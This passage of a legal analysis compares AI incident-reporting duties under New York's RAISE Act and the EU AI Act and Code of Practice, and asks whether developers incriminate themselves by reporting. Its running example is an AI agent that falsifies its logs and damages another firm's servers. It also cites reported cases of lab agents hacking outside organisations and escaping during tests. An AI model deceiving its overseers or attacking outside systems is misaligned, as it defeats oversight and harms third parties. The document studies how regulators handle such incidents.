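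The argument is more useful against a claim for compensation, though the developer could probably make the argument without section 1427(3). The developer's report could also weaken the argument, since the developer has already told the state that its agent subverted its controls.

### What DIGIT could change by regulation

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking authority broad and suggests that it may seek a leading role in AI like the one it has had in cybersecurity for almost a decade. But DIGIT's power to add duties is much clearer than any power it may have to protect the companies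 that report.

DIGIT probably could not create a use limit. The limit would have to bind the Attorney General, an elected official whose power to sue comes from the Act. A regulation that stopped her from relying on incident reports would take away part of that power, which is hard to describe as implementing the Act. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. Giving up some enforcement to obtain more candid reports looks like a similar policy choice.

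DIGIT has more freedom over its own referrals. It could probably announce that it will treat prompt and full disclosure as a reason not to refer a report to the Attorney General. It could not promise never to refer such reports, because the Act requires it to consider doing so, and the Attorney General could still ask for them.

A non-admission clause would be easier, at least in a weak form. DIGIT designs the reporting form and could state on it that filing is not an admission of a violation. If a plaintiff presented the report as a confession, a court might give that statement some weight but would not have to.

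Cooperation credit depends mainly on the Attorney General. DIGIT can choose when to impose its own daily fines, but it has no control over the larger penalties. As in California, the Attorney General could publish a leniency policy without new regulation.

DIGIT could instead use section 1429 to increase developers' legal exposure from reporting. For example, it could require a second report, 30 days after the first, explaining the cause of the incident. A developer that discovered a skipped check on day 20 would then have to disclose it or commit another violation. DIGIT would learn much more about why safeguards fail, but developers could no longer lawfully withhold a skipped check from the state by filing only a bare report.

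The state's announcements in late 2026 focused on registration. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its portal on November 10 and that large developers must register by January 1. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on the small news blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the portal is behind a login. The post also quotes the department's page for developers, which says the public will be able to report incidents once the law is in effect. The post mentions no policy on using developers' reports in enforcement.

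The legislature could add a use limit itself. DIGIT could propose one in the annual report it must produce from 2028, which includes any changes to the Act that it recommends.

### The example incident in New York

The Act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A model on sale to the public would almost certainly be covered, but an unreleased model might not be if it runs only on servers in other states and nobody in New York works on it. The developer in the example uses its agent internally, so where the model is built and run could determine whether it has to report. For this section, the developer is assumed to have a research team in New York that helped build the model.

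On a Monday, engineers find that the agent has falsified its logs. By Wednesday they have ruled out a test as the explanation and agreed that the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The report is due by Saturday, or earlier if the facts known on Monday already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Nobody has noticed that the company skipped a check, so even a candid report does not mention it.

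The California report is due about a week and a half later, and by then the developer knows about the check. If it mentions the check to California, it will probably want to amend its New York report too, in case officials compare the two. Omitting the check is risky because New York's Attorney General may already be investigating. DIGIT may have referred the first report within days, and an investigator with the date and description could request the records of every safety check on that model. The more likely such a request is, the less the developer gains by leaving the check out of its California report.

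Neither state's law prevents the other state from acting on the same lapse. If the developer promised the check in a framework it published for both states, each Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the skipped check.

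## The EU duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company usually reports to a national regulator that can also order the product off the market and, in Germany at least, fine the company. In New York, the office that receives a report must pass it to the Attorney General before it can lead to a large penalty. The EU's maximum fines are much higher than those in New York or California, but unlike those states, the EU requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company disclosed its own violation.

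### Who must report, and what counts

The provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products that need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices and lifts, and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The internal agent in the example incident fits neither description, so its developer would not have to report the damaged servers under Article 73.

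Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats an incident as the cause of harm that would probably not have occurred without it. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. A provider that files a report therefore tells an authority that its product probably caused serious harm, which is part of what an injured person would have to prove to claim compensation.

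An AI system can meet every legal requirement and still injure someone, so a provider can report an injured patient without conceding that anyone acted unlawfully. In the fundamental-rights category, however, the reportable outcome is itself a breach of law. A provider can hardly report that its recruitment software rejected women, for example, without saying that someone broke equality law.

The software company's report could incriminate its customer, the employer that used the software, because EU employment law forbids employers to discriminate. The report could also raise questions about whether the software company had tested its training data for bias, as the AI Act requires.

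Under the Commission's draft, companies need to report only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. They don't have to report minor cases, but a company that files a report concedes that the infringement was significant and large-scale. California's narrower definition of deception has the same effect.

In several industries, the AI Act requires providers to report only incidents in the fundamental-rights category. Article 73(10) sets this limit for medical devices because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries. Article 73(9) sets the same limit for sensitive uses where the provider has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and the draft applies this to much of critical infrastructure and finance. Medical device manufacturers, power companies and banks would therefore send AI regulators only the reports that come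 closest to admitting a breach.

### Deadlines and the duty to investigate

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. Whatever the state of its inquiries, it must also meet these limits:

| Event | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
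| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the event is also a serious incident. A company could therefore have two days to report an event that is, by legal definition, an infringement.

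To meet the deadline, a provider may file an incomplete report followed by a complete one. The follow-up is optional in California and New York. Article 73 does not define a complete report or set a date for it, though the Commission's draft form leaves the definitive cause for the complete report. A provider that learns on day 30 that a test was skipped will find it harder to omit that fact than a developer in California would.

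After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before making any change that could obscure the causes. The European Commission's examples include updating the software of the components involved, changing log files, overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools.

This rule can force a company to disclose what went wrong before it has finished investigating. For example, if engineers want to restore a safeguard that a colleague switched off, the provider must first describe the change to the authority, which reveals that the safeguard was off, even though it doesn't need permission to make the change. The draft also expects companies to respond to authorities within 24 hours, which leaves little time for lawyers to agree on wording.

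The authority may also hear about the incident from the organisation using the high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer. A deployer must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, so a hospital's account could reach the authority two weeks before the provider's.

### What the authority does with a report

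The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. If a product presents a serious risk and no other measure can eliminate it, the authority must have the product withdrawn or recalled, or ban its sale. For a company with one main product, a recall could cost more than a fine. A recall also does not depend on fault, so a provider that broke no rule could still lose its market because of a truthful report.

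The national authority must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if the authority takes no action. The notification follows the procedure for the EU's rapid alert system, through which regulators in other countries can receive the information.

If the report concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets those bodies request any information that the authority holds under the Act and that they need for their work. Some of them can impose penalties under their own laws, so a report filed under the AI Act could lead to a discrimination or data protection case.

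Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they learn confidential in order to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests, the conduct of investigations, and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings. Authorities may still exchange information with each other and issue warnings, and the article does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law. As in New York, confidentiality does not stop an authority that lawfully has a report from using it to prove a violation.

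The July amendments also changed where some companies report. A company or corporate group that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national regulator. This does not apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products, or to systems for critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office forwards the relevant information to the regulator in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

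New Article 75a(8) provides that information collected under Article 75a "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". Article 75a covers the AI Office's own investigations, while incident reports arrive under Article 75. Even if a court extended the limit to reports, officials could still use them to fine a company for violating the AI Act, because enforcing the Act is one of the Regulation's purposes. The limit would mainly prevent officials from using the reports to enforce other laws.

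### Fines, and a gap for companies that do not report

Article 99 caps fines for prohibited AI practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and fines for breaching most duties concerning high-risk systems at €15 million or 3%, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). A company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two figures applies in each case, except to smaller companies. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million for skipping a required test, compared with $1 million in California for breaking its framework.

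The 3% ceiling does not clearly cover a failure to report. Article 99(4) lists the duties it covers, and Article 73 is not among them. The list does include providers' duties under Article 16, one of which is to have a quality management system with procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider without such procedures is clearly covered, but one that has them and ignores them once could reasonably argue that only national penalties apply. An authority could answer that a procedure is not really in place if nobody follows it.

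Companies that report to the AI Office cannot make this argument, because the European Union's amendments allow that office to fine them under the 3% ceiling for infringing any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. A model developer that fails to report an incident could therefore be fined hundreds of millions of euros, while a company that built its product on someone else's model could pay very little for the same failure.

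Leaving the violation out of a report is riskier. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate the causes and inform the authority of "the nature of the non-compliance". Article 16 incorporates this duty, so the 3% ceiling on fines applies. California and New York do not require developers to disclose the underlying violation unprompted, but the EU often will once Article 20 takes effect.

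### Credit for disclosing a violation

Article 99(7) lists circumstances that authorities should consider when deciding whether to impose a fine and how much it should be. These circumstances include how the authority learned of the infringement, in particular whether, and to what extent, the company notified the authority. They also include the company's cooperation in remedying the infringement and its efforts to reduce the harm.

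Coming forward can count in a company's favour when an authority decides on a fine, but it does not give the company immunity. The authority may decide not to fine the company, or it may still impose a heavy fine after considering the disclosure. The Act sets no percentage for the reduction, so a company's lawyers cannot work out in advance how much disclosure will lower a fine.

A company earns this credit for notifying the *infringement*, not just the incident. If it reports that a patient suffered harm but omits the test it skipped, it has not disclosed the infringement. Even a full report may earn little if the law required it. The EU's data protection authorities took this view of an almost identical factor in the General Data Protection Regulation, saying in 2017 guidelines that merely fulfilling the duty to notify a data breach does not count in a company's favour. If AI regulators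 adopt the same approach, Article 20 will weaken the credit, because it will often require companies to disclose the non-compliance too.

The AI Office can also reward cooperation during an investigation by accepting a company's commitments to comply with the law, making them binding and closing the case. It can reopen the case if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so the company has a reason to disclose everything. If the office instead finds a violation, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

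### Draft guidance with no non-admission clause

The Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published only a draft, with a reporting form, on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

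The Commission's separate form for general-purpose models states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The draft guidance for high-risk systems contains no such statement. The final guidance or form for those systems could include one, but it would not bind a national court and would be awkward in a report about an infringement.

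The draft gives four aims for the reporting duty: early warning, accountability for providers, timely corrective measures and public trust. It does not discuss whether the risk of fines might make companies less candid. Some passages are unfinished, including the list of what cooperation involves, so the final version could still explain how authorities will treat a company that voluntarily discloses a violation.

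### Germany sets no limit on using reports

The AI Act leaves each country to choose its regulators and set the remaining penalties. Germany did so in July 2026 with a law called the KI-MIG (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, supervises AI systems unless the law assigns them to another body, such as the financial regulator. Section 17 lets these market surveillance authorities impose fines, so in Germany the same body receives incident reports and enforces the law.

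The KI-MIG does not limit how authorities may use incident reports. Section 9(5) allows the authorities to exchange information, including trade secrets, when their tasks under the AI Act strictly require it, and to use that information in their proceedings. These authorities include data protection regulators and the competition office. Bans on using evidence under other German laws still apply, but the section does not create a new one.

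Under Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, authorities may use a company's data-breach notice in fine proceedings against that company only if it consents. The KI-MIG does not extend this limit to AI incident reports.

The KI-MIG also does not clearly punish a company that fails to report. Section 15 lists additional offences, with fines of up to €50,000, but a breach of Article 73 is not among them. Simmons & Simmons explain that the list covers only offences that Article 99 does not already penalise, so the drafters may have assumed that Article 99 covers a failure to report. If they were wrong, a German company that hides a single incident might not be fined for failing to report it, even though the amended AI Act requires member states to set penalties for any infringement.

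German courts have reduced fines for companies with effective compliance systems, but the KI-MIG excludes the general provisions they relied on for fines under Article 99. According to the law firm, a company may still be able to make the same argument under Article 99(7), but German courts have not yet decided this.

### When the duty takes effect

Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change that date. They postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the rules for them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

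*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules, concludes that providers of AI in regulated products have had to report serious incidents since August. If so, they must report incidents before the rules on testing, data and risk management apply to them. A report filed during this period could lead to a recall or a lawsuit, but it could not prove a breach of those rules.

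The law is probably best read as giving the duty no practical effect yet, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant start date, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to new units of the same model. A system that went on sale in 2026 and whose design never changes significantly might therefore never be subject to Article 73, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

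### A harmed patient

Suppose that in 2029 the developer from the example incident has just launched a hospital product, built on its model, that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The system gives low priority to a patient with internal bleeding, who survives with permanent organ damage. The developer then discovers that it breached the AI Act by skipping a test that its own risk-management process required.

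Who reports, and to whom, depends on who built the system and whether it is legally a medical device:

| Hospital system | Who reports | Receiving office | What Article 73 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a medical device, and the developer built both model and system | The developer | AI Office | Any serious incident |
| Not a medical device, and another company built the system on the developer's model | The other company | Regulator in the hospital's country | Any serious incident |
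| Medical device | The system's provider | Authority chosen by the hospital's country | Only infringements of fundamental-rights law |

If the product is not a medical device, the developer has at most 15 days to report the injury to the AI Office. The first report can be incomplete. Once the developer knows about the skipped test, Article 20 requires it to disclose that too if the system presents a risk. A report that mentions only the injury, often the cheapest choice in California, would then add a second violation.

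Suppose each violation would cost the developer €10 million and the AI Office had a 60% chance of discovering a concealed test. Hiding the test would then have an expected cost of 0.6 × €20 million for two violations, or €12 million. A candid report would cost €10 million, or €8 million if the office reduced the fine by a fifth. Concealment would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below 50% without the reduction, or below 40% with it. The hospital's own report and the AI Office's power to inspect records make discovery more likely.

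But software that ranks patients by urgency will often be a medical device. The developer would then report the injury under device law, and Article 73 would apply only in cases such as the system systematically giving lower priority to patients from one ethnic group. Even without such a pattern, the injury report could reveal the skipped test. In Germany, the authorities that supervise medical devices also enforce the AI Act for the AI in them, so the report may reach an office that can impose the fine.

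## The EU rules and Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act regulates the most capable models, whatever products companies build on them. It may therefore require a report about the internal agent in the example incident, even though Article 73 does not cover that agent. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice also promise to explain which of their safeguards failed. They send that explanation to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission can fine them.

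### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. "Serious incident" has the same meaning as in Article 73, so one of the four listed harms must already have occurred.

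The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. It sets no minimum revenue, so a developer too small to face a penalty in either state could still face a fine in the EU.

The Act does not specify what a report must contain or how many days a company has to file it, but the Code specifies both for companies that sign it.

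### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

Analysts at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories to the Code get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and other experts, says that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. That wording fits the Act better, because the Act reserves the formal presumption for official European technical standards.

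A company that breaks a commitment in the Code does not automatically break the law. The Commission would have to show that the company also breached the Act, for instance the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whereas California's Attorney General can act solely because a company broke its own framework. But a signatory that has relied on the Code to show compliance with the Act will find it hard to argue that it still complied while ignoring the Code.

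### Nine items of information

Incident reporting is the subject of Commitment 9 of the Code. Under Measure 9.2, a signatory reports:

1. the start and end dates of the incident;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the material showing how the model was involved;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
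7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis;
9. any patterns from monitoring the model after its release that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The Commission published a reporting template based on this list on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A company that has not signed the Code could send less, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its shorter report satisfied Article 55.

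### Deadlines and updates

The first report covers items 1 to 7. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Days to file the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

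The filing period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code allows later filing only in exceptional circumstances.

The five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A signatory could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the four harms listed in the Act, although the Code expressly names cyberattacks.

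Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. It must then file a final report covering all nine items within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate related systemic risks. A company could delay its root cause analysis by resolving the incident slowly, but it would have to keep filing updates with whatever it had learned.

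Signatories must also keep their documentation for at least five years after writing it or after the incident, whichever is later.

### Why these reports are more incriminating

Unlike California's form, the Code requires a root cause analysis, which must cover "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The Code's glossary defines these mitigations to include governance measures, such as carrying out the company's own safety framework. If a company skipped a check it had promised in its framework, and this contributed to the incident, the omission is probably a failure that the final report must describe.

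The developer's lawyers might read the requirement more narrowly. They could argue that the root cause analysis concerns the factors that contributed to the model's outputs, and that a check that would only have caught the agent afterwards did not affect those outputs. This argument is weaker against item 3, which belongs in the first report and covers events that led indirectly to the incident.

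Data on near misses can be just as damaging. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose a developer's monitoring had caught its released model falsifying logs three times, without harm, before a fourth attempt damaged someone's servers. The developer would have to report the three earlier episodes if it had noticed a pattern reasonably likely to be connected to the incident. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a record of ignored warnings is good evidence of negligence.

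An incident may also force the company to write a second document that could be used against it. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to review their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their adherence to it has materially weakened. The review must include any instances since the last review in which they did not adhere to the framework, and explain why. The Commission can ask for this review even if the company keeps it in its own files.

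Some wording softens these duties. Companies report "to the best of their knowledge", so a developer that has not yet discovered a skipped check cannot be expected to mention it. The level of detail required depends on the severity of the incident. But the developer must investigate the causes, and its report must record any required information that it does not yet have. If it already knows the cause, it cannot honestly list it as missing.

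Signatories may redact a report only as far as other EU law requires. For example, they could remove an employee's name to comply with data protection law, but they could not remove a fact just because it was embarrassing. A company might argue that EU case law on self-incrimination allows it to withhold an admission, although that case law gives companies less protection than individuals.

### How the drafts treated admissions of fault

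In recital (j) of the Code, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Commitment 9 does not contain this clause.

An earlier version gave the clause more prominence. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included it in the commitment on incident reporting itself. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left it out of both the preamble and the main commitment, with the detailed measures in a separate document. The final Code put it in the recitals. In the meantime, the reporting duties became stricter:

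| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-admission clause | In the reporting commitment | In a recital |
| When to report | After confirming the model's involvement | On reasonable suspicion |
| Deadline | No undue delay | 2 to 15 days |
| Near misses | Reporting encouraged | Connected patterns must be reported |
| Keeping records | At least 12 months | At least 5 years |
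| Use limit | None | None |

The second draft of the Code had no limit on how the AI Office could use incident reports, so the drafters apparently did not remove one. In their notes on that draft, they record requests to clarify what counts as a serious incident and how companies should identify and report one, but they mention no request to restrict how the AI Office uses the reports.

Moving the clause to a recital probably made little practical difference, because the Commission could rely on the facts in the report either way. The Commission's statement to the same effect, accompanying its template, is more useful to a developer because the Commission enforces the rules. act legal compares this approach to data-breach reporting, where a notice does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

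The template also has no clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, though act legal expected one. A company that guesses at a cause in its first week should therefore write in the text that the guess is provisional.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Four articles of the AI Act set out the main powers and safeguards:

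- Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either because the information it has is insufficient to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks.
- Article 93 lets it request measures, including withdrawing a model from the market.
- Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, such as receiving reasons for a decision and, normally, a chance to be heard first.

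An incident report can lead the Commission to use each of these powers in turn. If a company reports that a model's undetected tendency to deceive caused an incident, the Commission can request the results of the company's tests for that tendency, or run the tests itself if the company never did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedural rules, allows the Commission's evaluators to ask for the model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have.

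Article 93 also lets a provider avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, as in the AI Office's investigations of high-risk systems, but here the commitments must reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can refuse the offer. A developer that discloses a failed safeguard early, with a plan to repair it, is in a better position to propose commitments than one whose failure the Commission discovers.

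### How the Commission sets a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

The Commission can impose these fines for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act. It can also fine a provider that does not answer a request properly, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. The requirement of intent or negligence protects a company that took reasonable care, but California's ban on breaking a framework has no such requirement.

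When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount would be proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said it may treat commitments under a code as a mitigating factor. A company that signed the Code and largely followed it can therefore expect some credit. A company that signed but ignored the relevant commitment has a much weaker claim to credit, and its signature may even be evidence that it understood what it should have done.

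Unlike Article 99(7), which covers high-risk systems, Article 101 does not mention voluntary disclosure. The Commission could still consider a developer's candour when judging whether a fine is proportionate, but the developer's lawyers cannot cite a rule that says so.

The Commission has made such credit predictable in cartel cases. Since 1996 it has had a published leniency policy under which the first company to confess can escape a fine altogether. It does not appear to have published anything similar for AI developers.

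A company can challenge a fine before the EU courts. Article 101 allows the courts to cancel or reduce the fine, but also to increase it.

### Rights of defence and the use of information

The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes, and must be correct, complete and not misleading.

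The developer cannot see the European Commission's file until it receives those findings. Even then, the Commission generally gives the developer itself only the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full documents. A developer writing its incident report therefore does not know whether an employee or the victim has already told the Commission about a skipped check, which makes an incomplete report riskier.

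The rules restrict how the developer's side may use documents from the Commission's file. Anyone who obtains them may use them only in the same proceedings or in related cases under the AI Act. Article 8(5) preserves the Commission's power to disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement", even though its file is confidential. The rules do not stop the Commission from using an incident report against the company that filed it, or provide for a lower fine in return for one.

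The Commission can act urgently before it opens fine proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on the basis of an apparent infringement. A first report, written within days of a cyberattack, could supply that basis before the developer has finished investigating.

The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, or five years after a continuing infringement ends. A request for information restarts this period, but the total is normally capped at ten years. The Code requires developers to keep incident records for about as long as the basic five-year period, so the records should still exist when that period ends. For example, if a developer skips a check in January 2027 and an incident follows in March, the basic period for fining the omission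 ends in January 2032, and the developer must keep its records of the incident until at least March 2032.

### Good faith, and the first requests for information

In questions and answers published in 2025, the Commission said that if signatories did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would regard them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. This leniency was for the Code's first year, and the Commission said it would enforce all the obligations, with fines, from 2 August 2026. The promise addressed companies that were still setting up their procedures. In making this promise, the Commission did not say how it would treat a violation revealed by an incident report.

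In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. It also launched channels for whistleblowers, complainants and companies that build on others' models, which make it easier to check a developer's account.

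Some requests reportedly concern real incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient. The companies still faced formal questions after disclosing voluntarily, but the disclosure may not have caused those questions, since the incidents were public and the Commission said it had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

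The Commission can request information as an early step, without opening fine proceedings. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have opened any such proceedings under Article 101. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. With limited staff for technical investigations, the office will probably rely heavily on what developers tell it.

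The two investigations may also settle how far the duty to report extends. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that this exclusion protects the companies because the agents escaped during tests. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the OpenAI incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the exclusion applies, reporting such an escape is voluntary, and no rule prevents the Commission from using the report to investigate matters the Act does cover.

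### The example incident under the Code

Article 55 may not apply to an agent that the developer uses internally. A recital to the AI Act suggests that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose agent runs on an unreleased model therefore has a reasonable argument that it owes no report. The Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including use by the signatory itself, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

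Suppose instead that the agent runs on a model already on sale in the EU, and that the developer has signed the Code. The agent's deception would not be reportable by itself, but the damage to the other company's servers would be if it counts as serious harm to property. Because the agent carried out a cyberattack, the five-day limit would apply. If the skipped check contributed to the incident, the reports might proceed like this:

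| Day | Event | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer learns that its agent damaged the servers | – |
| 5 | First EU report due | The harm and the chain of events, as far as known |
| 12 | The developer discovers the skipped check | – |
| 15 | California report due | The four required items, with no field for the cause |
| 33 | First EU update due | New information, including the skipped check |
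| 90 | The developer resolves the incident | – |
| 150 | Final EU report due | All nine items, including the root cause analysis |

The first EU report creates no more risk for the developer than the New York report, because nobody has found the skipped check yet. By day 33, the developer knows about the check and has promised to update the report with what it has learned. It could lawfully have left the check out of its California report on day 15, but the Code soon requires it to report the check. California's Attorney General would not automatically see the update, because the Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under suitable confidentiality arrangements.

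The developer might still leave the check out. That would break its promise under the Code, and probably its duty under Article 55 to report relevant information. The AI Office could then request the records of every safety check on the model, and the developer would have to disclose the omission or risk a separate fine for an incomplete or misleading answer.

The developer could still be fined for skipping the check, even if it disclosed the omission by day 33. Disclosure would let it argue that it had kept its reporting commitments, which the Commission must take into account. It would also let the developer offer a binding commitment to run the check and repair its monitoring. The Commission could accept that offer and close the matter, or quote the developer's root cause analysis in its preliminary findings.

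## Whether a company can refuse to incriminate itself

By day 33, the developer in the example has to tell the AI Office about the check it skipped. A person suspected of a crime could often refuse to make such a statement under the privilege against self-incrimination, the right to stay silent when the state demands evidence of one's own guilt.

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody shall be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". American companies do not have this privilege against self-incrimination. EU law gives companies a small part of it. They must hand over facts and documents, but the European Commission cannot force them to admit that they broke the law. In both places, employees have more protection than their employers.

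### Why American companies have no privilege

The American rule dates from *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A federal grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges, was investigating tobacco companies under antitrust law. It ordered Hale, the secretary and treasurer of MacAndrews & Forbes, to testify and to bring the company's agreements and correspondence with other firms. He refused, partly because the answers and papers might incriminate him. The prosecutor offered him immunity under a 1903 statute. He still refused, and a judge held him in contempt.

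The U.S. Supreme Court decided that the immunity removed any danger to Hale, so he had no grounds to stay silent. The immunity did not cover the company, but Hale could not claim the privilege on its behalf because the privilege is personal. The Court added that a corporation is "a creature of the State" and receives special powers from it, so the state may check how the corporation uses them. The justices also worried that antitrust law would be useless if companies could withhold the evidence, since outsiders can rarely prove a secret agreement. Outsiders can also rarely prove that an AI developer skipped a safety check in private.

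The Court did give companies some protection under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It considered the order for MacAndrews & Forbes's papers far too broad. An Attorney General who reads an incident report therefore cannot demand every document the developer owns, but a request for the safety records of one model would be much easier to defend.

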